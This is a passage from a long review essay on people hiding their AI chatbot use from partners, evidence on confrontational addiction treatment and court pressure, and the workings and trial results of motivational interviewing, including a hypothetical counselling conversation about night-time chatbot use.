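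People who favour monitoring can rightly object that silence is risky too, because secrets come out. Suppose a man hiding his chatbot use has a 50% chance of being found out, and would lose 4 if he were. His expected loss from silence is then 2, and with *S* = 2 and *C* = 6 the threshold for confessing drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Monitoring can therefore encourage confession, but it can also encourage better hiding. If he opens a second account on his work phone, the chance of discovery falls and the threshold rises again.

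People don't actually do this calculation, and shame can keep them silent even when the odds favour telling. The rule is still useful for thinking about what happens to information after an ultimatum. Suppose the man uses the chatbot for 24 hours a week, and his partner knows this because she has seen the log. She demands that he stop. He cuts down to 18 hours but admits to two.

| | Before the ultimatum | After | Fall |
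|---|---|---|---|
| Actual use (hours a week) | 24 | 18 | 25% |
| Admitted use (hours a week) | 24 | 2 | 92% |

He is still up late most nights after the ultimatum, but what he tells her suggests the problem has nearly ended, and she is now less likely to ask about it. She would do better to count school runs than to rely on his account. A company or researcher who relied on users' own reports would make the same mistake on a larger scale.

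### How much people hide

The most relevant figures on adult couples come from *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% often chatted with an AI that acted as a romantic partner. Among regular users, 30% said their real partner knew nothing about it, 11% said their partner was somewhat aware, and 14% said mostly aware. Users whose partner knew something guessed, on average, that the partner knew of about 37% of the use.

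Of the frequent users who were hiding their use, 69% said it was somewhat or extremely important that their partner not learn its full extent. The report's summary gives the same figure for users in general, which makes secrecy sound more widespread than the main text supports. The share who found it easier to discuss their feelings with the AI also differs, at 68% in the summary and 88% in the main text. The publishers, the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, campaign for marriage, and the report calls AI romance "counterfeit". The survey still has some value, but its exact percentages are not reliable.

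Some people hide their chatbot use from their partner because they expect a bad reaction. Among frequent users who had not fully told their partner, 52% thought the partner would disapprove and 34% thought that telling would damage the relationship. Among all regular users, including those whose partners already knew, half expected a positive reaction. Willoughby and colleagues see a contradiction between these findings, but they may be consistent because they cover different groups. People may tell their partner mainly when they expect a good reaction, much as the disclosure rule would suggest.

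Nearly half of those holding something back did not expect disapproval, so it can't be the only reason for concealment. Convenience probably matters too. About 42% of frequent users said secrecy took little or no effort, and the most common platform was ChatGPT, which doesn't stand out on anyone's phone.

People have hidden everyday uses of chatbots as well as romantic ones. When chatbots were newer, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, surveyed 180 users and found that 112 of them (62%) had kept some use secret. One participant in an earlier study they describe, a non-native English speaker, used ChatGPT to polish emails to professors and hoped the professors would never find out.

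Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 300 users, separating people who would stay quiet unless asked from those who would deny their use when asked directly. For general information searches, 16% intended to conceal their use even if asked. For creative writing, academic writing, schoolwork, job tasks and social connection, the figure was 54%. The difference was mainly explained by how harshly people expected others to judge them, while personality and background had no significant effect. The experiment measured intentions in 2024, when many schools and employers were still working out their rules, so the percentages have probably dated, though the role of expected judgement is less likely to have changed.

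Gambling, like chatbot use, leaves no smell on the breath, so studies of gamblers can help show how much relatives know. Magnusson, Nilsson and colleagues (2019), in *Level of Agreement Between Problem Gamblers’ and Collaterals’ Reports*, asked 133 Swedish gamblers and a relative or friend of each how much the gambler had lost in the past 30 days. Agreement was only fair, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An estimated 14% of the relatives and friends reported no losses, compared with 6% of the gamblers.

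Gamblers and their relatives reported similar average losses, and in 43% of pairs the relative named the higher figure. If concealment alone explained the mismatches, relatives should have consistently guessed too low. Relatives were often just unsure, rating their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, against 74 for the gamblers. Gamblers are also poor at estimating their own losses, so a mismatch need not mean that they lied.

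These relatives probably knew more than most, because each pair had signed up for treatment together and many of the gamblers played online, where the relative could have looked up the account. Even so, spouses and other partners had a poor idea of the gambler's debts, with agreement of 0.36, compared with 0.75 for parents. Magnusson and colleagues also cite a survey in which 29% of problem gamblers, but only 5% of social gamblers, preferred to gamble online because it was easier to hide.

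### Whether pressure causes the hiding

The man in the example had hidden his conversations for months before his partner mentioned them, so her pressure cannot have started the hiding, though it might prolong it. The same is true of the 30% in *Secret Soulmates* whose partners didn't know about the chatbot and so can't have nagged about it. Those users may have been embarrassed, wanted privacy, or feared looking unfaithful. They may also have predicted their partner's reaction from an earlier argument about something else, which would be a kind of pressure, but a survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations.

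When pressure and hiding occur together, either can cause the other. A partner who catches someone hiding his chatbot use has good reason to press harder. Very heavy use could also cause both, since it gives the partner more to complain about and the user more to conceal.

The closest evidence comes from smokers. *How Do People Experience and Respond to Social Control From Their Partner?* reports three studies in which couples filled in daily diaries. In the second, both partners smoked and wanted to quit. On days when one partner used more negative control than usual, such as nagging or trying to make the other feel guilty, the other hid more. This held for both men and women, but men were also more likely to do the opposite of what their partner wanted. Positive control had no effect on hiding.

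The diaries compare each person's days with one another, so a secretive temperament can't explain the pattern. But the order of events within a day is unclear. A smoker might hide a cigarette after a scolding, or the partner might scold the smoker after finding the packet. Negative control on one day did not predict hiding on the next, which counts against a lasting effect but not an immediate one. These couples had also agreed on the goal, whereas the man with the tablet has not agreed to anything and might react more strongly.

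The Swedish gambling study is only weak evidence that pressure leads to concealment. Relatives, especially parents of grown-up children, had apparently pushed some gamblers into taking part, and parents' reports of losses tended to match the gamblers' own less closely than partners' reports did. But parents saw the gambler about three days a week and partners nearly every day, which alone could explain the difference.

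A trial could settle the matter if it measured actual use separately from what the relative believes. With the users' consent, researchers would record time on the chatbot from the device and ask the relative every few weeks to estimate it. The hidden share is the recorded time minus the relative's estimate, divided by the recorded time. In the ultimatum example, that is 16 of 18 hours, or 89%.

Assigning some couples to ultimatums would be hard to justify. Researchers could instead take relatives who already make threats, train a random half of them to state the same facts without threats, and put the others on a waiting list. Relatives in both groups would misjudge the hours somewhat, but random assignment would spread those errors evenly. If the hidden share of use then fell further among the trained families, pressure had been causing some of the concealment. If it stayed equally high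 in both groups, users had other reasons for hiding their use, and a gentler approach alone would not have led them to disclose it. People who agree to have their phones logged are likely to be less secretive than most, so even a good trial might underestimate the effect of pressure on concealment.

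## What trials of confrontation and compulsory treatment found

Researchers have not run trials of ultimatums with chatbot users, but they have tested confrontation on drinkers, drug users and offenders since the early 1970s. They often followed people for months, so they could check whether those who argued back in the session also kept drinking.

### From Tiebout to the "hot seat"

Tiebout suggested that therapists could break down an alcoholic's defences to hasten surrender. His ideas spread partly because he was close to Alcoholics Anonymous (AA), though AA's own meetings were gentle. White and Miller write that members answered one another with their own experiences and avoided direct feedback or advice.

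Confrontational addiction treatment began in California. In 1958 Charles Dederich, who had been sober in AA for less than a year, began hosting rowdy discussion meetings, fell out with local AA groups and founded Synanon, a community in which former addicts treated one another. Its central practice was the Game, a leaderless session in which members ridiculed and verbally attacked each other to break down their defences. Early communities of this kind also shaved members' heads or made them wear nappies. By the mid-1970s, more than 500 American programmes followed Synanon's model.

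In 1967 Hazelden, an influential treatment centre, began using the "hot seat". One patient sat in the middle while the rest of the group judged him against a list of 23 items, 22 of which were character defects. Staff later decided this was too harsh, so they moved the chair back into the group and renamed it the "love seat". In 1985 Hazelden publicly disowned confrontation. In a 2001 survey of treatment staff, however, 46% agreed that "confrontation should be used more".

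White and Miller point out that confrontation changed as it spread. At Synanon, everybody gave and received criticism, and members supported each other as intensely as they attacked. In later programmes, staff confronted clients who could not confront them in return, some of whom were there only because a court had sent them.

### What happened to drinking and drop-out

White and Miller reviewed four decades of research and found no trial showing that confrontational counselling was effective. The table lists six of the trials they describe.

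| People in the trial | Alternative to confrontation | Result of confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| 46 inpatients, Norway, 1972 | Usual treatment alone | No significant difference in drinking after six months |
| Male inpatients, Mississippi, 1973 | Aversion therapy with electric shocks | No better |
| Group therapy patients, 1978 | Behavioural group therapy | Four times the drop-out rate, and no significant difference among those who finished |
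| 100 offenders, Canada, 1983 | Usual institutional treatment | No better overall, and more reoffending among those with low self-esteem |
| Patients in Australia, 1989 | One session of advice | No difference, despite lasting seven weeks |
| 137 older veterans, Dallas, 1992 | A programme with empathic staff that built self-esteem | Less than half the abstinence rate after 12 months |

The drop-out rate matters because comparing only the people who finish ignores everyone who left. Suppose 100 people start each kind of group, and 10 leave the behavioural one while 40 leave the confrontational one. If half of those who stay improve and nobody who leaves does, the improvement rate among finishers is 50% in both groups, even though 45 people improve in the behavioural group and only 30 in the confrontational one.

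The Canadian finding about self-esteem concerns only part of the sample, and such findings often arise by chance, but an earlier trial with 150 prisoners makes it more believable. Prisoners in daily two-hour confrontational groups ended up with lower self-esteem than the control group and did no better on work, drugs or arrests. If confrontation lowers self-esteem, people whose self-esteem is already low may well suffer most.

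The Dallas result is the most striking in the table, but tone may not explain all of it, because the two programmes had different staff and aims.

Several of these trials were also too small to be conclusive. If confrontation raised abstinence from 30% to 50%, a trial the size of the Norwegian one would fail to detect this about seven times in ten. A lack of significant differences therefore doesn't prove that confrontation has no effect. But a treatment that helped that much would still have slightly better results than the alternative in most small trials. In the Norwegian trial and the 1978 one, the small differences favoured the alternative.

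Showing patients films of themselves clearly failed in one study and may have helped in another. In the 1950s the French psychiatrist Carrère filmed patients while they were drunk and showed them the film once they were sober. He reported that 45% of 65 patients had stayed abstinent, but did not say for how long. In the first randomised trial of the method, in 1971, 56% of the film group dropped out, compared with 10% of the control group, and everyone in the film group relapsed soon after discharge. The Romanian study of 2007, in which a clinician explained the symptoms on the film, reported fewer relapses, but the researcher who gave the treatment also collected the results and knew who had received it.

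White and Miller have a stake in the question. Miller founded motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for change, and he taught it as the opposite of confrontation. Their review also describes trials one by one rather than pooling the results. But other people ran most of those trials, and several of them had expected confrontation to work better.

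### Miller's comparison of two styles

Miller, Benefield and Tonigan compared the two approaches directly in a trial, *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993). They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to three groups. One group had a two-session check-up immediately with confrontational counselling, another had it immediately with client-centred counselling, and the third waited for it.

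Both styles included feedback on the client's own drinking. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing*, explain that the confrontational counsellor tried to persuade clients to change and challenged them when they resisted. The client-centred counsellor listened, reflected back what clients said and drew out their own concerns. The same counsellors used both styles, so neither style could do better merely because it had better counsellors.

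The questionnaire in *Measuring a motivational interviewing practice orientation in criminal justice practitioners* includes a confronting and a reflective reply to a young man who wants to stay sober but can only afford to live with his brother, who drinks. The confronting reply warns him that his brother won't be serving his sentence for him. The reflective reply acknowledges that he wants to stay clean and that living with his brother makes this difficult.

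Drinking fell by 57% overall within six weeks of the check-up and stayed down a year later. According to White and Miller, the reduction was 69% with client-centred counselling and 41% with confrontational counselling. The difference was not statistically significant, and an even split would have put only 14 people in each group. The confronted clients had also received personal feedback, which may have helped them cut down despite the way the counsellor delivered it.

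The researchers then coded audiotapes of what counsellors had actually done. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client drank a year later, with a correlation of 0.65. Differences in confrontation therefore accounted statistically for about 42% of the variation in drinking (0.65 squared). If the calculation included all 42 clients, the true correlation plausibly lies between about 0.43 and 0.80, which is strong even at the lower end.

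A correlation between confrontation and later drinking still does not show that confrontation made people drink. Suppose that, whatever a counsellor says, his ten moderate drinkers will have 10 drinks a week next year and his ten heavy drinkers will have 40. The heavy drinkers argue more, so he confronts each of them eight times a session and each moderate drinker only twice. The number of confrontations then perfectly predicts how much each person will drink, even though confrontation has no effect on their drinking.

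*Alcohol Treatment Matrix cell B1*, a British guide to alcohol research, includes this explanation, suggesting that the heaviest drinkers may have exasperated their counsellors. In a 2006 comment, *Confrontation and resistance as chicken and egg*, Miller discussed which of the two comes first. The parent-training studies had already found that clients' resistance changes how therapists behave.

Clients in the client-centred group resisted about half as much as those in the confrontational group. Because clients were assigned at random, the counselling style must have caused most of that difference. Miller and Rose report that clients who resisted more also drank more at 6, 12 and 24 months, but resistance was not randomly assigned, and those clients may have been the least willing to change from the start. Testing whether confrontation increases drinking requires comparing the two assigned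 groups, and that comparison, between the 69% and the 41% given earlier, leaves the question open.

In a later Swiss study, 18 counsellors with very different levels of experience held 20-to-30-minute sessions with young army conscripts whose drinking was risky. According to the *Alcohol Treatment Matrix*, sessions with even one confronting remark or piece of unwanted advice reduced drinking no more than no counselling did. Again, the most stubborn conscripts may have provoked those remarks, so it is hard to tell whether the remarks caused the poor results.

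An experiment described in the same guide avoids this problem, though it didn't involve alcohol. Ninety people did stressful arithmetic, and the experimenter randomly gave them dismissive replies (such as that it was only adding and subtracting), understanding replies or none. The dismissive replies made people more agitated, less safe-feeling and less willing to take part again, while the understanding replies made little difference. At home, several kind remarks might therefore not make up for a belittling one.

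### When confrontation helps

Douglas Polcin, a researcher at the Alcohol Research Group in California, and several colleagues asked drinkers and drug users about being confronted. They defined confrontation as a warning about the harm that alcohol or drugs might do, which is far milder than the Game. Among 323 people entering residential recovery homes, 80% had received at least one such warning, most commonly from family or friends. They generally found the warnings supportive, whoever gave them. Those who used more, and those who thought staying sober would be hard, found them most helpful.

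In interviews with 38 substance users, the confrontations they found helpful seemed legitimate to them, came from someone they trusted and respected, and offered hope and practical support. Unhelpful ones seemed hypocritical or openly hostile, or came from someone they were already fighting with. Mulia, Polcin and Jones (2009), in *Understanding the context of confrontation*, argue that researchers need to separate these conditions before they can understand what confrontation does.

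In *Relatives’ Perspectives on What Works to Reduce Problematic Alcohol Use*, Van den Bulck, Rozema and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 relatives of older Dutch drinkers who had taken part in a programme. Relatives mentioned practitioners' confrontation of the drinker, firm speech and empathy among the things that had helped.

These accounts show that people can value a frank warning, but not how often one works. They come from residents of a recovery home, who have already accepted help, so they would leave out anyone the same warning had driven away from treatment.

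Personality may explain some of the disagreement. Karno and Longabaugh (2005), in *Less directiveness by therapists improves drinking outcomes of reactant clients*, rated videotaped sessions with 141 clients in alcohol treatment for how directive the therapist was and how prone the client was to reactance, or resistance to being controlled. Among clients with medium or high reactance, those with more directive therapists drank more over the following year. Among clients with low reactance, the therapist's directiveness made no difference. The reactant clients did worst when therapists interpreted, confronted or introduced the topics.

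*What do we know?* (2004), an earlier paper also by Karno and Longabaugh, discusses a related result from Project MATCH, a large American trial of alcohol treatments. How well the treatments worked depended partly on how prone the patient was to anger.

Karno, Longabaugh and Herbeck (2009) then tried to repeat the finding about reactance in *Patient reactance as a moderator of the effect of therapist structure*. According to the summary reproduced by Alcohol Reports (2009), it held for patients in aftercare, who had already completed a more intensive programme, but not for those whose main treatment was outpatient. It did not predict how soon patients took their first drink in either setting.

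Wider research on psychotherapy suggests that some people benefit from firm direction. *Resistance/Reactance Level*, by Beutler, Harwood and colleagues, combined 12 studies with a total of 1,102 patients. Highly resistant patients did best with non-directive therapy, while patients with little resistance did better with directive therapy. The benefit of matching the therapy to the patient's level of resistance was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large. *Intake Characteristics as Predictors of Psychotherapy Outcome in a Practice Research Network* cites an analysis of 1,208 patients that showed the same pattern.

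Directive therapy includes setting homework and choosing topics, so this does not support insulting clients. Another weakness is that Karno and Longabaugh (2005) rated reactance from the therapy sessions themselves, so a client who looked naturally defiant may have been reacting to a pushy therapist. Relatives have an advantage in judging reactance because they have usually known the person for years and seen how he takes instructions from other people.

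In *Talking With Patients Resistant to Changing Their Drinking*, Saitz recommends that doctors seeing a resistant drinker hold back information and advice and spend most of the time listening. He adds that the 2005 study did not directly address general health care.

### Courts, threats and rewards

Judges in the United States have sometimes added confrontation to drunk drivers' punishment by sending them to hear panels of people whose lives other drunk drivers had devastated, often by killing a relative. White and Miller describe a trial in which judges randomly ordered some offenders to attend such a panel on top of the usual penalties. First offenders who attended were as likely to reoffend as those who did not, while repeat offenders who attended reoffended significantly more than those who did not. Offenders generally said they left the panels feeling ashamed, guilty and humiliated.

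Drunk-driving offenders randomly assigned to a 15-hour confrontational workshop did no better over 18 months than those given home-study materials.

Everyone in these trials was already under a court's authority, so the trials tested the content of the panels and workshops rather than the effect of compulsion. A test of compulsion would compare people whom a judge orders to attend a treatment with people who are only offered the same treatment. The results of a court order would probably also depend on whether the programme was good or humiliating.

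Some evidence supports threats from employers and relatives. *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment* (DiClemente, Bellino and Neavins, 1999) cites a study of 263 inpatients in alcohol treatment. Those who had come because they might lose a job, a driving licence or a spouse did better than those under no such threat. Patients who had already suffered one of these losses did worse than those who had not. A threat may motivate people only while they still have something to save. But patients with a job and a marriage also have more support and often less severe problems, which could produce the same pattern even if the threats had no effect.

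Contingency management uses a more precise consequence, paying or otherwise rewarding a patient for each urine sample that tests free of drugs. It doesn't require the patient to admit to being an addict or the staff to decide whether he is lying. DiClemente and colleagues report that such rewards worked significantly better than standard treatment without them, although outside incentives mainly helped with short-term abstinence. In one study of smokers, money worked less well than encouraging them to take personal responsibility, in both the short and the long term.

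People's own reasons for change seem to matter more than outside pressure. In another study that DiClemente and colleagues cite, outpatients who had both strong reasons of their own and strong outside pressure had the best attendance and stayed in treatment longest. Those with few reasons of their own had the worst outcomes, however much pressure they were under.

Only one of these studies directly compared rewards with verbal attack. In 1976, MacDonough compared alcoholism patients on a token-economy ward, where they earned tokens for desired behaviour, with patients in intensive confrontational therapy. Half of the patients on the token-economy ward improved, compared with none in confrontational therapy. White and Miller call the study small, and the two settings may have differed in other ways.

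Firm rules can also be acceptable to the people who live under them. In focus groups described in the Recovery Research Institute's *Understanding What Motivates Recovery Residents*, participants thought that drug tests and zero-tolerance policies strengthened residents' motivation. These were opinions, and people who hate such rules can avoid recovery homes that have them.

Consequences without hostility look more promising than verbal attack, at least while the consequences remain in place. The evidence for rewards is positive. The effects of threats are hard to separate from those of patients' circumstances, and studies of verbal attack found results ranging from no benefit to harm.

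### What could carry over to chatbots

The effect on arguing is the most likely to apply to chatbot users. Miller's clients resisted because of how a counsellor talked to them, and that explanation doesn't depend on alcohol. But they had answered advertisements about drinking, whereas the man with the tablet had not asked anyone about his evenings. The *Alcohol Treatment Matrix* similarly distinguishes people who seek treatment, who may want an expert to tell them what is wrong, from people approached without having asked for help, who have given no such permission. A teenager who asks an online forum how to quit Character.AI may therefore welcome bluntness that the man would resent.

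The man can't easily leave the household the way patients drop out of treatment, but he can do the equivalent by refusing to discuss the subject or agreeing to everything just to end the conversation. The warning about low self-esteem may also apply, particularly to users who have nobody else to turn to. A hostile confrontation could make them lose one of their few remaining human contacts.

Polcin's interviews suggest that the partner's timing also matters. On the evening she finds months of conversation about herself, she is hurt and he is defensive, so he may well hear even a fair warning as an attack. She could say the same things a few days later and offer to change a habit of her own, such as watching television until eleven. That would restore some of the give and take that confrontation lost after Synanon, without bringing back the ridicule.

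The size of these effects won't carry over to chatbot use. The abstinence and relapse rates come from people dependent on alcohol or drugs, many of them in hospital, and most chatbot users have no need to abstain. Feedback would not necessarily cut chatbot use by 57% either. A counsellor can compare a client's drinking with national norms and test his liver, but time spent on chatbots is by itself a poor guide to harm, so a user would learn little about whether he has a problem from a comparison with the average user.

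Adults in a relationship also lack a court's power to make each other attend treatment. They could use rewards, but they would need something to replace the urine test. Whether the man does the school run would be a better measure than his recorded hours of chatbot use, which he could lower by opening a second account.

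## How motivational interviewing works and how well

Motivational interviewing starts by asking why the man with the tablet talks to a chatbot until two in the morning, and whether part of him wants to stop. Rewards might get him back on the school run, but they wouldn't answer those questions. Miller designed the method for ambivalent people, who want both to change and to carry on. When a counsellor argues for change, an ambivalent client tends to argue against it, so the method has the client make the case for change instead. *See One, Do One, Order One*, the plan for a trial on hospital wards, describes the aim as having patients talk themselves into changing.

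### The four steps

The conversation begins with engaging, which means helping the client become willing to talk. The counsellor asks open questions, which need more than a yes or no, and offers reflections, which restate what the client said or seemed to mean. A client can correct a reflection without having to defend himself. *Comparative efficacy of psychological interventions for internet gaming disorder* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also lists summaries and affirmations, which acknowledge a strength or an effort.

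Next the counsellor and client find a focus. The man's partner would choose the chatbot, but he might choose his tiredness or the marriage. The counsellor can suggest a topic, but the client has to agree to it.

The counsellor then draws out the client's reasons for change. "I can't keep missing breakfast with the kids" is change talk, a statement in favour of change. "It's the only time anyone listens to me" is sustain talk, a statement in favour of staying the same. The counsellor acknowledges both but asks the client to say more only about the change talk. The counsellor may also help the client notice that the behaviour conflicts with something the client cares about.

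Planning starts when the client talks more about how to change than about whether to. The client can plan a change much smaller than stopping. *The effectiveness of abstinence‐based and harm reduction‐based interventions*, a review of help for homeless people, therefore classifies motivational interviewing as harm reduction unless a trial indicates otherwise.

SAMHSA tells counsellors not to teach, instruct or give unsolicited advice, but they can still pass on facts. A counsellor asks what the client already knows and whether he wants to hear more, gives the information briefly, and then asks what the client thinks of it. Advice a person invites should also provoke less reactance. The client must be able to say no, because otherwise the counsellor is still lecturing him.

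### A conversation about falling asleep

Maria, a hypothetical nurse, talks to a chatbot in bed every night until she falls asleep. She has told her doctor that she is exhausted and has agreed to see a counsellor.

He begins with an open question, "What does the chatbot do for you at night?" Maria says it is the only thing that stops her replaying her shift, which is sustain talk. He offers a reflection, "It quietens your head when nothing else does." She nods, then adds that she was up until two on Wednesday and drifted across the white line on the way to work. That is change talk, so he asks another open question, "What was that like?" She says it scared her because her daughter was in the back.

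The counsellor uses a double-sided reflection, which puts both sides of Maria's ambivalence into one sentence: "It settles you, and it also kept you up so late that the drive frightened you." He mentions the drive last because he hopes she will respond to that part. Maria says she can't drive like that again, but she isn't giving the chatbot up. He replies with an affirmation, "You spotted the danger yourself and came to talk about it", and then asks permission to give advice: "Would you like to hear what some other people have tried?"

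She would. He says that some people chat earlier in the evening and play an audiobook in bed, since an audiobook doesn't reply, and he asks what she makes of that. Maria thinks it would fail after a bad shift but might work before an early one. They move on to planning, and he asks how confident she is, from 0 to 10, that she could manage it on Sunday. She says six. He asks, "Why six and not three?" To answer, she has to list what is in her favour, which is more change talk. Asking "Why not nine?" would have drawn out sustain talk. She decides to try the audiobook on Sunday and Tuesday and keep the chatbot for the other nights.

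Suppose that when Maria mentioned the white line, the counsellor had said, "You're addicted to that thing, and you could have killed your daughter." Maria might well have replied, "I'm not addicted. I'd worked four nights running, and everybody looks at their phone in bed." She had raised the danger herself, but would now be explaining it away. The reply is invented, but Patterson and Forgatch recorded the same kind of shift when therapists began to confront their clients. The counsellor could still recover by reflecting back to Maria that she was worn out before she picked up the phone.

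### Why the method is not neutral

In the first version, Maria gave one reason for using the chatbot and one against, and the counsellor deliberately pursued only the reason against. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment*, a trial with gamblers, describes the method as empathic counselling combined with consciously directed action towards change. Some professionals overlook the directed part. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions*, the plan for a trial of a chatbot that would use motivational interviewing, calls the method "non-directive". The counsellor gives no orders, but he does choose which of the client's statements to dwell on.

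A neutral counsellor would have explored the comfort Maria gets from the chatbot as fully as her drowsy drive to work. Neutrality suits decisions in which the counsellor should not favour either answer, such as whether to have a child. Few people would want a counsellor to be neutral about drowsy driving. It is harder to say whether the counsellor should be neutral about Maria chatting in bed on her nights off, because that may do her no harm.

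### Results for alcohol and drugs

*Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs* (2023) covers 93 trials with 22,776 people. It is a review by Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials. Clients usually had one to four sessions of about an hour each. The review expresses results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. If drinkers' weekly totals had a standard deviation of ten drinks, an effect of 0.48 would mean about five fewer drinks a week, and an effect of 0.12 about one fewer. In the table, positive numbers favour motivational interviewing, and a dagger marks results statistically distinguishable from zero.

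| Compared with | Straight after | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48† | 0.20† | 0.12† | 0.12 |
| Usual treatment | −0.14† | 0.07 | 0.12† | 0.06 |
| Assessment and feedback without counselling | Not measured | 0.09 | 0.24† | 0.24† |
| Another active treatment | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Motivational interviewing works better than no treatment for a while, but it has not been shown to work better than other active treatments at any point. Different trials contributed to each column of the top row, six to the first and nineteen to the second, so the decline from 0.48 to 0.12 may not mean that the benefit wore off. The benefit over assessment and feedback appeared only later, and the long-term figure is based on three trials. Cochrane judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias and had at best moderate confidence in any of these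 results.

The second row matters most for the argument about confrontation. Usual treatment included telling people their screening results, advising them to stop and handing them leaflets. Straight after treatment, people who got this did slightly better than those who got motivational interviewing, and the later differences were tiny. So these trials are not evidence that plain advice to stop does much worse than drawing out a person's own reasons. Plain advice is different from hostile confrontation, which few trials have directly compared with motivational interviewing. Miller's small 1993 trial is one of them.

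Newer reviews are no more encouraging. *Psychosocial treatment options for adolescents and young adults with alcohol use disorder* combined two trials of motivational interviewing and found no significant difference in drinking after six months. *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* combined three trials with homeless people. Substance use fell by 0.27 standard deviations more with motivational interviewing, but the results varied so much that a new trial could plausibly find either a large benefit or a large harm. According to *Fresh Start*, a 2026 trial report, analyses of individual participants' data suggest that brief motivational sessions have smaller and shorter-lived effects on drinking than earlier estimates.

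One trial found a benefit that appeared late instead of fading. *The effects of motivational interviewing on patients with comorbid substance use* reports on 135 people admitted to a psychiatric emergency unit, half of whom had two motivational sessions on top of usual treatment. The groups barely differed during the first year, but after two years the motivational group had reduced its substance use by 7.3 more days a month than the other group. The patients reported their own use and knew which treatment they had received, and the difference may be due to chance, since it appeared only at the last of four follow-ups.

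Motivational interviewing is also used to keep clients in treatment. *Interventions for improving adherence to psychological treatments for common mental disorders* describes trials in which patients had motivational sessions before or during therapy. Some of these patients attended more sessions or were more likely to finish, but three of the trials found no greater improvement in anxiety. For alcohol and drug use, Cochrane found that motivational interviewing was no better than other active treatments at keeping people in treatment.

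### Gambling, gaming and internet use

For gambling, a closer parallel to chatbot use, the evidence has weakened. *The efficacy of motivational interviewing for disordered gambling* (2015) combined five trials and found that people gambled less often for up to a year but spent significantly less only in the first one to three months. *Motivational-interviewing-informed interventions for problem gambling and gambling disorder* (2025) combined seven trials with 796 people and found almost no effect. Differences in gambling frequency, spending and symptoms were at most 0.04 standard deviations after treatment and 0.10 at follow-up. The 2025 review concludes that earlier reviews had overestimated what the method achieves by itself.

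None of the seven trials met the proposed criteria for showing that counsellors had practised motivational interviewing. Supporters can therefore argue that the method hasn't had a fair test with gamblers. That argument also weakens the older favourable findings, because a good result doesn't make up for missing evidence of what the counsellors did.

Individual gambling trials have had mixed results. *Brief interventions for problem gambling* describes one in which a single motivational session led to less gambling, lower spending and less distress a year later than assessment alone. In another trial, one session of brief advice reduced gambling within six weeks compared with assessment alone, but no such result is reported for that trial's single motivational session.

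The largest relevant trial of internet use also found no benefit. Schmidt, Brandt and colleagues, in *Motivational brief interventions for adolescents and young adults with Internet use disorders* (2022), screened 8,230 German vocational students. Of those with signs of a problem, they randomly assigned 240 to be offered up to three motivational sessions by telephone and 257 to receive a brochure. Both groups had fewer symptoms after five and ten months, with no significant difference between them. More than a third of those offered counselling never took part in a session, which made a modest benefit hard to detect. But few of these students had looked for help, and neither has the man with the tablet, so he might not take up counselling either.

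Şahin and Ayaz-Alkaya report a much larger effect in *The effect of motivational interviewing on internet addiction and digital game addiction* (2026). They randomly assigned 90 Turkish pupils aged 14 and 15 to weekly group sessions for six weeks or to a control group that received nothing. On a scale from 12 to 60, the treated pupils' average internet addiction score fell from 54 to 35 six months later, while the control group's stayed at about 54. The final gap between the groups is nearly four standard deviations, about eight times the largest effect in Cochrane's table.

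An effect this large is hard to believe. One of the researchers ran the sessions, the pupils rated themselves, and the school did not allow audio recordings. After six weeks of discussing why they should play less, the pupils also knew which answers would please the researchers. The starting scores look odd too. They were close to the maximum, although 13 of the 44 treated pupils who finished the study used the internet for two hours a day or less.

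A German trial gives a more believable estimate of what intensive help can do. In *Efficacy of a short-term webcam-based telemedicine treatment of internet use disorders (OMPRIS)*, Dieris-Hirche, Bottel and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 180 people to four weeks of therapy by webcam or a waiting list. Average symptom scores fell from 12.1 to 6.8 with therapy and from 12.6 to 11.0 on the waiting list, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. The therapists combined motivational interviewing with cognitive behavioural therapy (which works on habits and the thoughts behind them), exercises in accepting boredom and frustration, and help with debts and other social problems. Nobody can tell how much the motivational interviewing contributed. Many participants had responded to advertisements, so they already wanted help.

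Gains can also fade quickly. In *Preliminary Outcomes of a Five-Session Motivation-Centered Program for Internet Gaming Disorder*, Zhou, Morita and colleagues (2026) tested a group programme that addressed students' motives for gaming but was not motivational interviewing proper. The treated students were about one standard deviation better off than the control group when the programme ended, but the difference was no longer significant a month later. The analysis left out 19 of the 63 students because their data were unavailable.

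Reviews of treatments for digital problems don't establish how well motivational interviewing works for them. *Therapeutic Interventions Targeted at Problematic Use of Digital Technology* (Balhara, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) covers 125 studies and reports an average effect of 2.68 standard deviations for psychological treatment of problematic internet use. Taken literally, that would put the average treated person ahead of more than 99% of untreated people. The review found signs that small studies had inflated some results, and it did not calculate a separate figure for motivational interviewing. Wang and colleagues looked for trials of motivational interviewing for gaming, but none of the six trials they included is labelled as motivational interviewing.

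### Whether people talk themselves into change

In theory, a skilled counsellor draws out more change talk, the client's own arguments for changing, and this leads the client to act. Researchers test this by counting change talk and sustain talk (arguments for staying the same) in recorded sessions and comparing the counts with what clients do later. Reviews of such studies have found that sustain talk predicts outcomes more consistently. Clients who voice more of it tend to do worse, but more change talk doesn't reliably predict better outcomes.

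Singla, Hollon and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal pathways of change in two randomized controlled trials*, studied 50 male harmful drinkers in Goa, India, who received a treatment based partly on motivational interviewing. To track the order of events, raters scored the counsellor's skill in the first session, other raters counted the client's statements in the second, and interviewers who did not know the scores measured drinking three months after enrolment. Counsellors with better general skills, such as warmth and empathy, had clients who voiced less sustain talk, and those clients later drank less. Change talk did not predict drinking. It was also not correlated with sustain talk, so a client who stops defending his drinking has not necessarily begun to argue against it.

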